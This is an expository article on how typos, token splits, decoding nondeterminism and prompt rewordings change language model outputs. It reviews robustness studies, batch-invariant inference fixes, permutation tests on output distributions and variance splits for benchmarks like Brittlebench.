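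Later layers can also undo the damage. Tsuji and colleagues tested each model only on definitions for which it had given the right word when there were no typos. After one typo, Google's Gemma 2 still gave the right word for 86% of them in its 2-billion-parameter version, 93% in the 9-billion version and 95% in the 27-billion version. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary typos cause wrong answers, because the researchers chose the definitions that the models answered most confidently, which makes errors less likely, and put the typo in the word that mattered most to the answer, which makes them more likely.

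### When the leading token changes

Under greedy decoding, a perturbation changes the chosen token only if another token's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the gaps unchanged, so the model chooses the same token.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 5 higher than that of its only serious rival, and a typo cuts the gap to 2. The probability of the correct token falls from 99.3% to 88%. Greedy decoding still gives the same output, but sampling at temperature 1 now produces the rival in 12% of runs instead of 0.7%. If the gap had started at 1, the same shift of 3 would have put the rival ahead and reversed the greedy answer.

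The model's probabilities can therefore shift a lot without changing its greedy answer. When the perturbation is random, the shift also differs from draw to draw, so the chance that the answer changes depends on the average shift, its spread, and the original gap.

### Why longer outputs behave differently

If a typo in the prompt changes the third word of the model's explanation, the model generates the fourth word from a context that differs in two places, the typo and the changed word. The rest of the explanation can then differ increasingly from the one produced without the typo, even if the typo itself has little further influence.

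Such a change is also more likely in a longer output. If a perturbation has a 0.1% chance of changing the leading token at each step, the chance of at least one change is 18% over 200 tokens and 63% over 1,000. This is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent or equally fragile. Because different explanations can lead to the same answer, comparing full texts will find more changes than comparing final answers.

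A longer output can also help a model recover. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This noise, designed to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, is far denser than ordinary typing errors. With its extended reasoning mode switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the clean problems and 43.4% of the noisy ones.

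In many responses, the model first wrote out a clean version of the problem. The final answer was right 93% of the time when that version was correct and 28% of the time when it contained errors, compared with 33% when the model didn't rewrite the problem. This fits the idea that an early mistake carries through to the answer, but the problems that are easiest to restore may also be the easiest to solve.

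Zhuo and colleagues then told the model to remove the meaningless characters, which raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. Adding a worked example instead raised it to 78.8%. Since the problems and the noise were of the same kind throughout, the new instructions caused the gain. Rewriting is a likely reason, but the instruction also told the model that the text was noisy, which could have helped by itself.

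The place where an output changes can matter more than how much of it changes. Li and colleagues argue that a perturbed summary can stay close to the original overall while one name, number or conclusion drifts. They built a fine-tuning method around this idea. It cuts a summary into segments at punctuation marks, represents each segment by an average of the model's internal vectors, and matches the segments from the clean and perturbed inputs. Each of the $U$ segments gets a drift $d_u$, which is 0 if the matched vectors point in the same direction. Training then reduces

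$$\bar{d} + \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta d_1} + e^{\beta d_2} + \cdots + e^{\beta d_U}\right)}{\beta}.$$

The first term, $\bar{d}$, is the average drift. For large $\beta$, the second term is close to the largest drift. If nine segments drift by 0.02 and a tenth by 0.5, the average is only 0.068, but the second term still strongly penalizes the tenth segment's drift.

Experiments on whether this training helps gave mixed results. Li and colleagues compared their method with SMART, which penalises differences across the whole output. They scored change in meaning, where lower is better. With the BART model, their method did slightly worse than SMART on CNN/DailyMail news articles (0.196 against 0.182) and slightly better on XSum, another news dataset (0.214 against 0.222). With a T5 model on biomedical articles, its outputs were much more stable (0.18 against 0.61) but not better, since under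 typos their word overlap with the reference summaries fell by 32%, against 5% for SMART.

None of these scores shows where the drift occurs. During training, Li and colleagues also compute the segment vectors while feeding the model the same reference summary for both inputs, so the drift is in the model's internal vectors, not in generated words. They use the plausible idea that failures concentrate in a few critical segments mainly to motivate the method. They leave to future work the tests that would separate the effect of the segment loss from that of the method's other component, a limit on how far the fine-tuned weights move.

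### How much depends on the token split

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens. To find out how much the tokens matter, researchers can keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens. For example, the word "cat" can be one token, "c" followed by "at", or three single letters.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed how text was split into tokens for three models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept on average 93.4% of its normal performance with random finer splits and 90.8% with every character as a separate token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The text itself was identical, so the change of tokens caused these losses. The Qwen model's losses are small considering that the new splits affected the whole question, whereas a typo usually breaks up one word.

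Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way can even improve accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers into threes from the left, so the position of the boundaries depends on the number's length. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as thousands separators do, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

All three models kept more of their performance on free-form answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that as a model writes, its own output, which has normal tokens, makes up more of the context and steadies the rest of the answer. The two groups of benchmarks also contain different questions, so this remains a hypothesis. The researchers have stronger evidence for the effect of instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to respond to requests. Models without it produced misspelled nonsense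 when every character of the prompt was its own token. One response began "I aam glade tio hear". When the researchers instruction-tuned such a model themselves, it became robust.

Most of this evidence comes from English text, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that the effect varies by language.

Zhuo and colleagues got similar results with larger models on GSM8K. Splitting the clean text into single characters lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 95.6% to 93.0% and that of Llama3.1-70B from 93.6% to 88.3%. Accuracy dropped much more for small models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

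The result was very different when noise characters merged with the text. After Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems. Inserting two As each time did less harm, although it added twice as much noise. They found that the tokenizer often joined a single "A" with its neighbours into other tokens. When they forced the tokenizer to split the same noisy text into single characters, the anomaly disappeared. The letters were the same in both tests, so the merged tokens must have caused the extra loss. The typo "youneg" is a much milder case of the same problem, because letters from "young" end up in tokens with other uses.

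The same study compared fixed and random amounts of noise. With exactly one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems without extended reasoning. With a random number from zero to two, averaging one, it solved 25.8%. An irregular pattern seems harder to filter out, but the difference did not hold for heavier noise. Accuracy was 4.7% with exactly two characters and 5.5% with a random number from one to three, so low that it could not fall much further.

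Another way to test the role of tokenization is to build a model without a subword tokenizer. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, trained models in which a small network turns the bytes of each word into one vector, a large network processes the sequence of words, and another small network writes the next word byte by byte. They compared these with ordinary tokenizer-based models at three sizes, using the same training data and nearly equal computation. Both did about equally well on normal text.

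When the researchers put the prompts in capitals, the tokenizer-based models lost three times as much accuracy as the byte-and-word models. A subword tokenizer gives "fox" and "FOX" separate tokens, and it often splits longer words in capitals into several pieces. A byte-and-word model also receives different bytes, but each word remains one unit. Given "THE QUICK BROWN FOX", the byte-and-word model continued with "JUMPED OVER THE LAZY DOG", while the tokenizer-based model wrote "by John Updike". The byte-and-word models also lost less accuracy when the researchers scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word.

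The comparison shows that a model's design affects its robustness, but it doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the byte-and-word models also have a different architecture and, at the larger sizes, more parameters (about 9.2 billion in the main network of the largest, against 7.0 billion for its counterpart). Experiments that change only how the text is split into tokens give better evidence about tokenization, and they suggest that this change alone causes a fairly small drop in strong models' performance.

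### Measurements inside the models

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to typos. A neuron here is one number inside a feed-forward network. To separate the effect of a typo from the effect of having more tokens, they also split the correct word into pieces, such as "y" and "oung", so that the clean text had as many tokens as the misspelled text. They defined typo neurons as the 0.5% whose activity rose most on misspelled text compared with both the normal and the split versions.

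Tsuji and colleagues then set these neurons to zero. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on misspelled definitions was 73%, compared with 87% when they switched off the same number of random neurons, so these neurons do contribute to the answer. But the loss was also 14 points on clean definitions, where accuracy was 84% compared with 98%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the loss was 6 points on both kinds of text. The neurons respond more strongly to typos, but they appear to be just as important on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably also process general features of grammar and word form.

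Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a wider set of measurements in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They used 300 Wikipedia passages to test four versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two small versions of Qwen2.5, from 2024. These models are old and small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters each, so the results may not carry over to current models.

The researchers applied six perturbations at several strengths. Only keyboard typos and synonyms come close to preserving meaning. The others replace characters, tokens or words at random, or shuffle a stretch of tokens. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that would have to be edited to turn one output into the other. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a sequence, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token. NLL was 3.92 on clean text. The table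 gives the results for the smallest GPT-2.

| Perturbation | Output divergence at 5% | Output divergence at 30% | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

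At a 5% rate, typos changed the output almost three times as much as random tokens did, but the typo rate is per character and the substitution rate is per token. A five-letter word therefore has a 23% chance of containing at least one typo, while token substitution at the same rate damages far fewer words. The larger effect doesn't show that a single typo is worse than a single random token.

The two output measures can also give different results. At a 30% rate, random tokens and random words changed the generated text by nearly the same amount, but random tokens raised NLL much more. When the rate of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, the output diverged further while NLL fell from 7.21 to 6.73. One likely reason is that heavy damage breaks the text into single characters, each of which is easier to predict than a whole word.

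Chan and colleagues compared internal vectors using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same overall geometry. Random characters and typos gave the lowest similarity to the clean text. But these perturbations also change the number of tokens, so the fortieth vector in one text may belong to a different word than the fortieth in the other. The researchers warn that their measure combines this misalignment with any real change in the representation.

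Their comparison with a deliberate attack has a better control. The attack picks positions at random, uses gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each position, and keeps the one that raises NLL the most. The control puts random tokens in the same positions. At a 5% rate, the attack changed the smallest GPT-2's output by 0.25 and the random tokens changed it by 0.18. At 30%, the figures were 0.64 and 0.57. The attack also produced higher average NLL and output divergence than the random tokens in all six models at both rates.

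Since the positions were the same, the choice of replacement caused the difference. The attack selects for higher NLL, so the extra change in the output is more informative than the higher NLL. Random tokens still changed the output about 70% as much as the attack did at the lower rate and 90% as much at the higher one.

Chan and colleagues also examined the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. They ran the model on a perturbed text, replaced one head's output with its output from the clean text, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

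$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $O$ is NLL or output divergence. This technique, called activation patching, is a real intervention, and it shows whether restoring a particular head improves the output.

The repair tended to be larger for copying heads, which raise the probability of the token they attend to. After Chan and colleagues accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, the rank correlation between copying and recovery in NLL was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. This is only a correlation across heads, and copying heads may matter more for some other reason. Patching requires the clean and perturbed texts to match position by position, so the researchers used it only for random tokens and shuffling, not for typos or synonyms.

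## Telling an input effect from the model's own randomness

A model's output can vary from run to run, so the outputs for an original and a perturbed prompt can differ even when the perturbation has no effect. Suppose a model answers a question with A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so a perturbation with no effect would appear to change the answer 18% of the time. A test of a perturbation can't be interpreted without this same-prompt baseline.

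Now suppose that the perturbed prompt gives A with probability 0.8. An original run and a perturbed run disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. It is tempting to subtract the baseline of 18% and treat the remaining 8 points as the change in the model's preferred answer. But the perturbed prompt also disagrees with itself more often than the original does, in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. Most of the 8 points come from this extra spread. Subtracting the average self-disagreement of the two prompts, which is 25%, leaves only 1 point. With $p$ and $q$ for the two probabilities of A, the calculation is

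$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{original against perturbed}}-\underbrace{\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average self-disagreement}}=(p-q)^2.$$

The remaining percentage point is the squared difference between 0.9 and 0.8. Subtracting only the original prompt's baseline can give a negative result. If the original prompt had given A with probability 0.8 and the perturbed prompt with probability 0.9, the result would be 26 − 32 = −6 percentage points.

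If A is the correct answer, accuracy on this question has fallen by 10 points, even though one point looks negligible. With an answer key, it is simpler to compare the two rates of correct answers directly. Summaries, advice and other free text may have no key, in which case the experimenter can only compare outputs with one another.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model's output can vary between runs on the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should bring this baseline variation down to zero. Atil, Chittams and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Stability*, ran five models five times each on identical prompts from eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with fixed seeds. On the median task, GPT-4o produced the same text in all five runs for only 3% of questions, though it chose the same answer for 90%.

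The least stable task was college mathematics, with 100 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 70% to 77% across the five runs. Llama-3-70B's ranged from 48% to 55%, and it gave the same answer in all five runs to only 39% of the questions. A researcher who ran the original questions once and a perturbed version once could easily have measured a drop of several points even if the perturbation had no effect. These models are now old. Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause of the variation, but later work has explained much of it.

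This variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token, and a different order can shift the logits slightly, enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

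Researchers have disagreed about why the order of additions varies. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it partly to the graphics processor (GPU), which runs many calculations in parallel and may combine the results in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) quotes this explanation and rejects it for ordinary text generation. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results. The paper argues that the order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of additions to suit the size of the batch, which can differ each time the same prompt is sent.

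Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) test the batching explanation in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran each text through a small Qwen2.5 model alone, then alone again, and then in a batch of 32. The second solo run is an identity control, which shows whether anything varies when the conditions stay the same. The top token was the same in both solo runs at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed it at 62 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart.

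A rate of 0.19% per token is enough to affect long outputs. Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They used bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups, or fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics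 problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point, although the model's text diverged between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems. With 32-bit numbers, the text diverged on 2.2%.

### Repairs, and models that cannot use them

Higher precision is one remedy, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Their alternative stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than working in 32 bits throughout.

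Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds, up from 26. Two widely used programs for running open models now offer the same kind of fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes one that users turn on with a single setting.

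Other fixes keep the fast routines and check their output. *LLM-42* (2026) compares the generated tokens with a slower, repeatable calculation. *MarginGate* (2026) checks only near-ties, about 19% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B, and still makes the whole output repeatable. Batch-independent routines alone do not guarantee the same output when the number of GPUs changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this problem.

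An exactly repeatable run under sampled decoding still needs a seed as well as batch-independent software. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the random choice of tokens, while the software controls the numerical differences.

Even if the original prompt gives the same output on every run, the perturbed prompt may not. On one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching never changed the gap between the top two logits when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, it changed the gap at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. They tested only a few lengths on a small model. Still, many perturbations change the number of tokens, so it is safer to repeat both the original and the perturbed prompt.

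Users of hosted models generally can't install any of these repairs, and many current models don't let them choose greedy decoding. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 all rejected the temperature setting, while Google's Gemini models accepted it and ignored it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's cloud service also rejected it. Users of such models can only measure the baseline. A handful of repeats isn't enough, because five identical outputs are weak evidence of stability, just as five draws without a flip are weak evidence of robustness.

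The size of the baseline also depends on whether the experimenter compares exact text or a particular feature of the output. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran three Claude 4.5 models 50 times on each of three coding prompts at temperature 0. Each model produced between 3 and 21 distinct texts per prompt, which differed in details such as variable names, spacing and comments. The feature under study was whether the model kept the test code it had been given. That result was the same every time, so its baseline was zero.

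*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares exact repeats with perturbed prompts. For GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was 0.24 with exact repeats and 0.57 with perturbed prompts. At temperature 0.7, the shares were 0.99 and 1.00. Almost every output was already unique at the higher temperature, so counting distinct texts could no longer detect an effect of perturbation, and the small gap doesn't mean there was none. Word overlap still differed somewhat, at 0.52 with exact repeats and 0.44 with perturbed prompts.

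Even where lowering the temperature works, it changes the model's expected score, whereas averaging over many runs reduces the noise without changing that score (Wang 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). If people will use the model with sampled decoding, testing it with greedy decoding measures a slightly different system.

### Comparing two distributions of outputs

When a model's outputs still vary between runs on the same input, a perturbation has an effect only if it changes the distribution of outputs. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a test for this, distribution-based perturbation analysis, which needs no answer key or access to the model's internals.

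The experimenter first collects $n$ outputs from the original prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and $n$ from the perturbed prompt, $y'_1,\dots,y'_n$. The similarity $s$ of two outputs is the cosine between their embeddings. This produces two sets of scores:

$$P_0=\{s(y_i,y_j): i<j\},\qquad P_1=\{s(y_i,y'_j): \text{all } i,j\}.$$

$P_0$, the same-prompt baseline, contains the pairwise similarities among the original outputs. $P_1$ contains the similarities between original and perturbed outputs. With five outputs per prompt, $P_0$ has 10 scores and $P_1$ has 25.

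The next step measures how far apart the two sets are. Rauba and colleagues treat each set as a probability distribution and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\omega=\frac12\sum_s P_0(s)\ln\frac{P_0(s)}{M(s)}+\frac12\sum_s P_1(s)\ln\frac{P_1(s)}{M(s)},$$

where $M$ is the average of the two distributions. If they are identical, $\omega$ is 0, and it grows as they overlap less.

To find out whether chance alone could produce such a value, the experimenter pools all $2n$ outputs, splits them at random into two groups of $n$, and calculates $\omega$ again as if one group had come from the original prompt. After $B$ random splits, the p-value is

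$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of splits with } \omega \text{ at least as large as observed}}{1+B}.$$

A small p-value means that random regrouping rarely separates the outputs as strongly as grouping them by their actual prompts does. Regrouping reuses the same outputs, so it needs no further calls to the model.

This reasoning relies on exchangeability, which means that if the perturbation has no effect, the pooled outputs all come from one distribution and it does not matter which are labeled "perturbed". Running the two groups at different times can break this assumption. If all the original runs happen in the morning and all the perturbed runs in the afternoon, a change in server load or a model update could make the groups differ. Alternating between the prompts avoids this. Using the same list of sampling seeds for both prompts is also a problem, because the outputs then form matched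 pairs instead of independent samples.

The experimenter must shuffle the outputs, not the similarity scores. Suppose that one of five original outputs is very odd. It lowers nine scores, 4 of the 10 in $P_0$ and 5 of the 25 in $P_1$. Shuffling the 35 scores would treat these nine as separate pieces of evidence. The shuffled results would then vary too little, and chance differences could look significant. When the experimenter shuffles outputs, the odd one takes its scores with it into whichever group it joins. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier version of the work, assumed that the similarity scores were exchangeable, and the 2025 paper corrected this.

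The p-value measures how surprising the difference is, and $\omega$ measures its size. Both are useful because with enough samples even a trivial shift becomes significant. But $\omega$ is rarely exactly 0 in a finite sample. Values around 0.2 were common in the experiments even where the test found no significant difference, so a reader should compare $\omega$ with its values from random splits rather than with zero.

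### What the test found

In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and a role in front of a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four other roles to change them: a comedian, a robot from the future, a child, and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The table counts the roles with a significant effect (p < 0.05).

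| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust because, unlike the two large models, they don't behave as expected. But Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, matches the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5 does and better than GPT-4. The test found no significant change in the answers of Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt for any role, which could mean that roles don't affect their answers or that the answers vary too much for the test to detect a change.

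A second experiment used descriptions of patients and asked for advice on cardiovascular disease. Some edits, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, but others should change it, such as a new cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group. Rauba and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well changes in a model's answers separated the two kinds of edit. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

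The results, which Rauba and colleagues give in full on their conference poster, were weak. Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.65, Phi-3-mini 0.56 and MagicPrompt 0.43. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of the irrelevant edits, the test detected a change for 23% of the relevant edits with Mistral-7B, the best result, and for 4% with GPT-3.5. Where the test detected nothing, the model may not have adjusted its advice, or it may have done so but the test may have had too few outputs to detect the change. The paper doesn't give the number of outputs per prompt, so a reader can't tell which is more likely.

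### Where the test can go wrong

The test can detect only differences that its similarity measure captures. Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with four embedding models. With OpenAI's ada-002, which they used for most experiments, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect. With each of the other three models, all four roles did. The finding that medical roles leave the answers unchanged therefore depends on the choice of embedding model.

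The result also depends on the measure used to compare the two distributions. In another repetition, the Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged two of the eight roles, two other measures flagged three, and three versions of energy distance flagged all eight. These counts don't support Rauba and colleagues' description of the significance decisions as comparatively consistent across measures.

The effect sizes ($\omega$) were more informative than the p-values here. With the Jasper embedding, the "doctor" and "child" roles both changed the answers detectably (p < 0.001), but the effect was far larger for "child" ($\omega$ = 0.48) than for "doctor" ($\omega$ = 0.07).

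The test also misses some changes because it never compares the perturbed outputs with one another. Suppose the original prompt gives A and B equally often and the perturbed prompt always gives A. Two original outputs agree half the time, and so do an original and a perturbed output. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are then essentially the same, and $\omega$ is close to 0, although the perturbation has made the output deterministic. Swapping the roles of the two prompts would reveal the change. So would subtracting the average of the two prompts' self-disagreement rates from the rate of disagreement between them. Here, 50% minus the average of 50% and 0% leaves 25 percentage points, or 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 change in the probability of A.

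Two distributions can differ even when a test finds no significant difference. In a third experiment, Rauba and colleagues gave the same prompt to different models and compared their answers with GPT-4's. GPT-2's answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). GPT-2 is a far weaker model, so it is hard to believe that the two produce the same distribution of medical advice. More plausibly, the test used too few outputs or too coarse a similarity measure to detect the difference.

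Reliable results for a single question require many outputs. Even with an answer key, an experimenter needs about 200 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 at the 5% significance level. The expense is in generating the outputs. The embeddings cost little, which Rauba and colleagues estimate at $2 to $13 for 50,000 perturbations.

Testing many prompts makes false positives more likely. The role experiment involved 72 tests, and if no role had any effect, three or four would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Eighteen were significant, so some of the effects are probably real, but the table doesn't show which. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Correcting only for the eight roles within each model lowers the threshold to 0.00625,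 and at least 7 of the 18 results would then no longer be significant.

For a benchmark of 500 questions, the corrected threshold is 0.0001. Five outputs per prompt are too few to reach it, because ten outputs can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the p-value cannot fall much below 0.004. The average effect over all 500 questions is much easier to measure, because run-to-run variation largely averages out, as does variation from the random choice of input change.

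### Experiments that isolate each source

When a perturbation is fixed, only run-to-run variation can obscure its effect on a question. The suitable design is to run the original and altered prompts repeatedly, alternating between them. The original runs provide the baseline, the altered runs show whether the spread has changed, and the difference between the average scores is the perturbation's effect.

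When a perturbation is random, greedy decoding can isolate the effect of which version is drawn. The experimenter generates many typo versions of a question and runs each one once. If decoding is repeatable, any differences between the outputs come from the typos. Running some of the versions twice, as an identity control like Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's, checks whether decoding is repeatable. This design can't be used with hosted models that reject or ignore the temperature setting.

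The crossed design varies both sources. It uses several draws, several runs of each, and repeated runs of the original prompt. To continue the earlier example, suppose that the original question gives A with probability 0.9. Half of its typo versions always give A, and the other half give it with probability 0.6, so the average over typo versions is 0.8. Pairs of outputs then disagree at these rates:

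| Pair of outputs | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, run twice | 18% |
| Same typo version, run twice | 24% |
| Two different typo versions | 32% |
| Original prompt and a typo version | 26% |

Two runs on the same typo version disagree 24% of the time on average. Using two different typo versions raises this to 32%, and the 8-point increase is the effect of which version is drawn. Subtracting the average of 18% and 32% from 26% leaves 1 point, which is the squared difference between 0.9 and the typo average of 0.8. Researchers can also use the same runs to calculate the shares of variance that studies report for whole benchmarks.

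Simpler designs would miss part of this. An experimenter who ran a single typo version many times would find either that typos raise the probability of A to 1 or that they lower it to 0.6, depending on the version. If the experimenter instead ran many versions once each, 20% of the answers would be B, but this could mean that every version produces B 20% of the time or that half of them produce it 40% of the time and the rest never do.

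Distribution-based perturbation analysis has the same limitation. If all the perturbed outputs come from one typo version, the p-value applies to that version. If each output comes from a new version, the p-value applies to the typo rule as a whole, but the test can't separate differences between typo versions from the model's run-to-run variation.

A fixed budget forces a choice between more draws and more runs. With $K$ draws and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is

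$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{KR}.$$

In the example, $\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}$ is 0.04 and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is 0.12. With twenty calls, the standard error is 8.9 points for 20 draws run once each, 10 points for 10 draws run twice, and 12.6 points for 4 draws run five times. If only the average matters, it is best to use a new draw for every call. Separating the two sources of variance requires running at least some draws more than once, and running ten draws twice is only slightly less precise than running twenty draws once.

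## How much variation in scores comes from wording

Benchmark scores vary because of wording, run-to-run randomness, and differences in difficulty between items. An experiment can measure how much each contributes by submitting every item in several wordings and every wording several times.

### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let $w$ be the wording of an item that perturbation $p$ and draw $k$ produce, and let $a(x, w)$ be the probability that the model answers item $x$ correctly given $w$. The split uses the law of total variance, under which the total variance of grouped results equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups.

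First, put all runs of the same item and wording into one group. Each result in it is 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of $a(1-a)$. The total is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_{x,w}\big[a(x,w)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,w}\big[a(x,w)\,(1-a(x,w))\big].$$

The first term still mixes items and wordings. Let $\bar a(x)$ be an item's average over its wordings. Grouping the values of $a$ by item and applying the law again gives

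$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\bar a(x)\big]}_{\text{items}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_w\,a(x,w)\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,w}\big[a(x,w)\,(1-a(x,w))\big]}_{\text{runs}}.$$

Suppose that two items have two wordings each, with these probabilities of a correct answer:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
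| Item 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Both item averages are 0.25 from the overall average, so the item part is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The wordings are each 0.1 from the average for item 1 and 0.2 from the average for item 2, so the wording part is $(0.1^2+0.2^2)/2 = 0.025$. The run part is the average of 0, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.16, which is 0.14. The three parts add up to 0.2275, so items account for 27% of the variance, wording for 11% and runs for 62%.

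A study that makes only one run per wording can't separate the wording part from the run part. If such a study uses many wordings, half like wording 1 and half like wording 2, the model gets item 1 right on 90% of the texts and item 2 on 40%. The variance within items then averages $(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6)/2 = 0.165$, which is the sum of the two parts. If the researchers attribute all of it to wording, wording appears to explain 73% of the variance instead of 11%.

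### Brittlebench and its score

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, derive the same three parts for Brittlebench, which they revised in October 2026. It has 15 perturbations in four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, deleted stop words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
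- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything the paraphrasing model likes.

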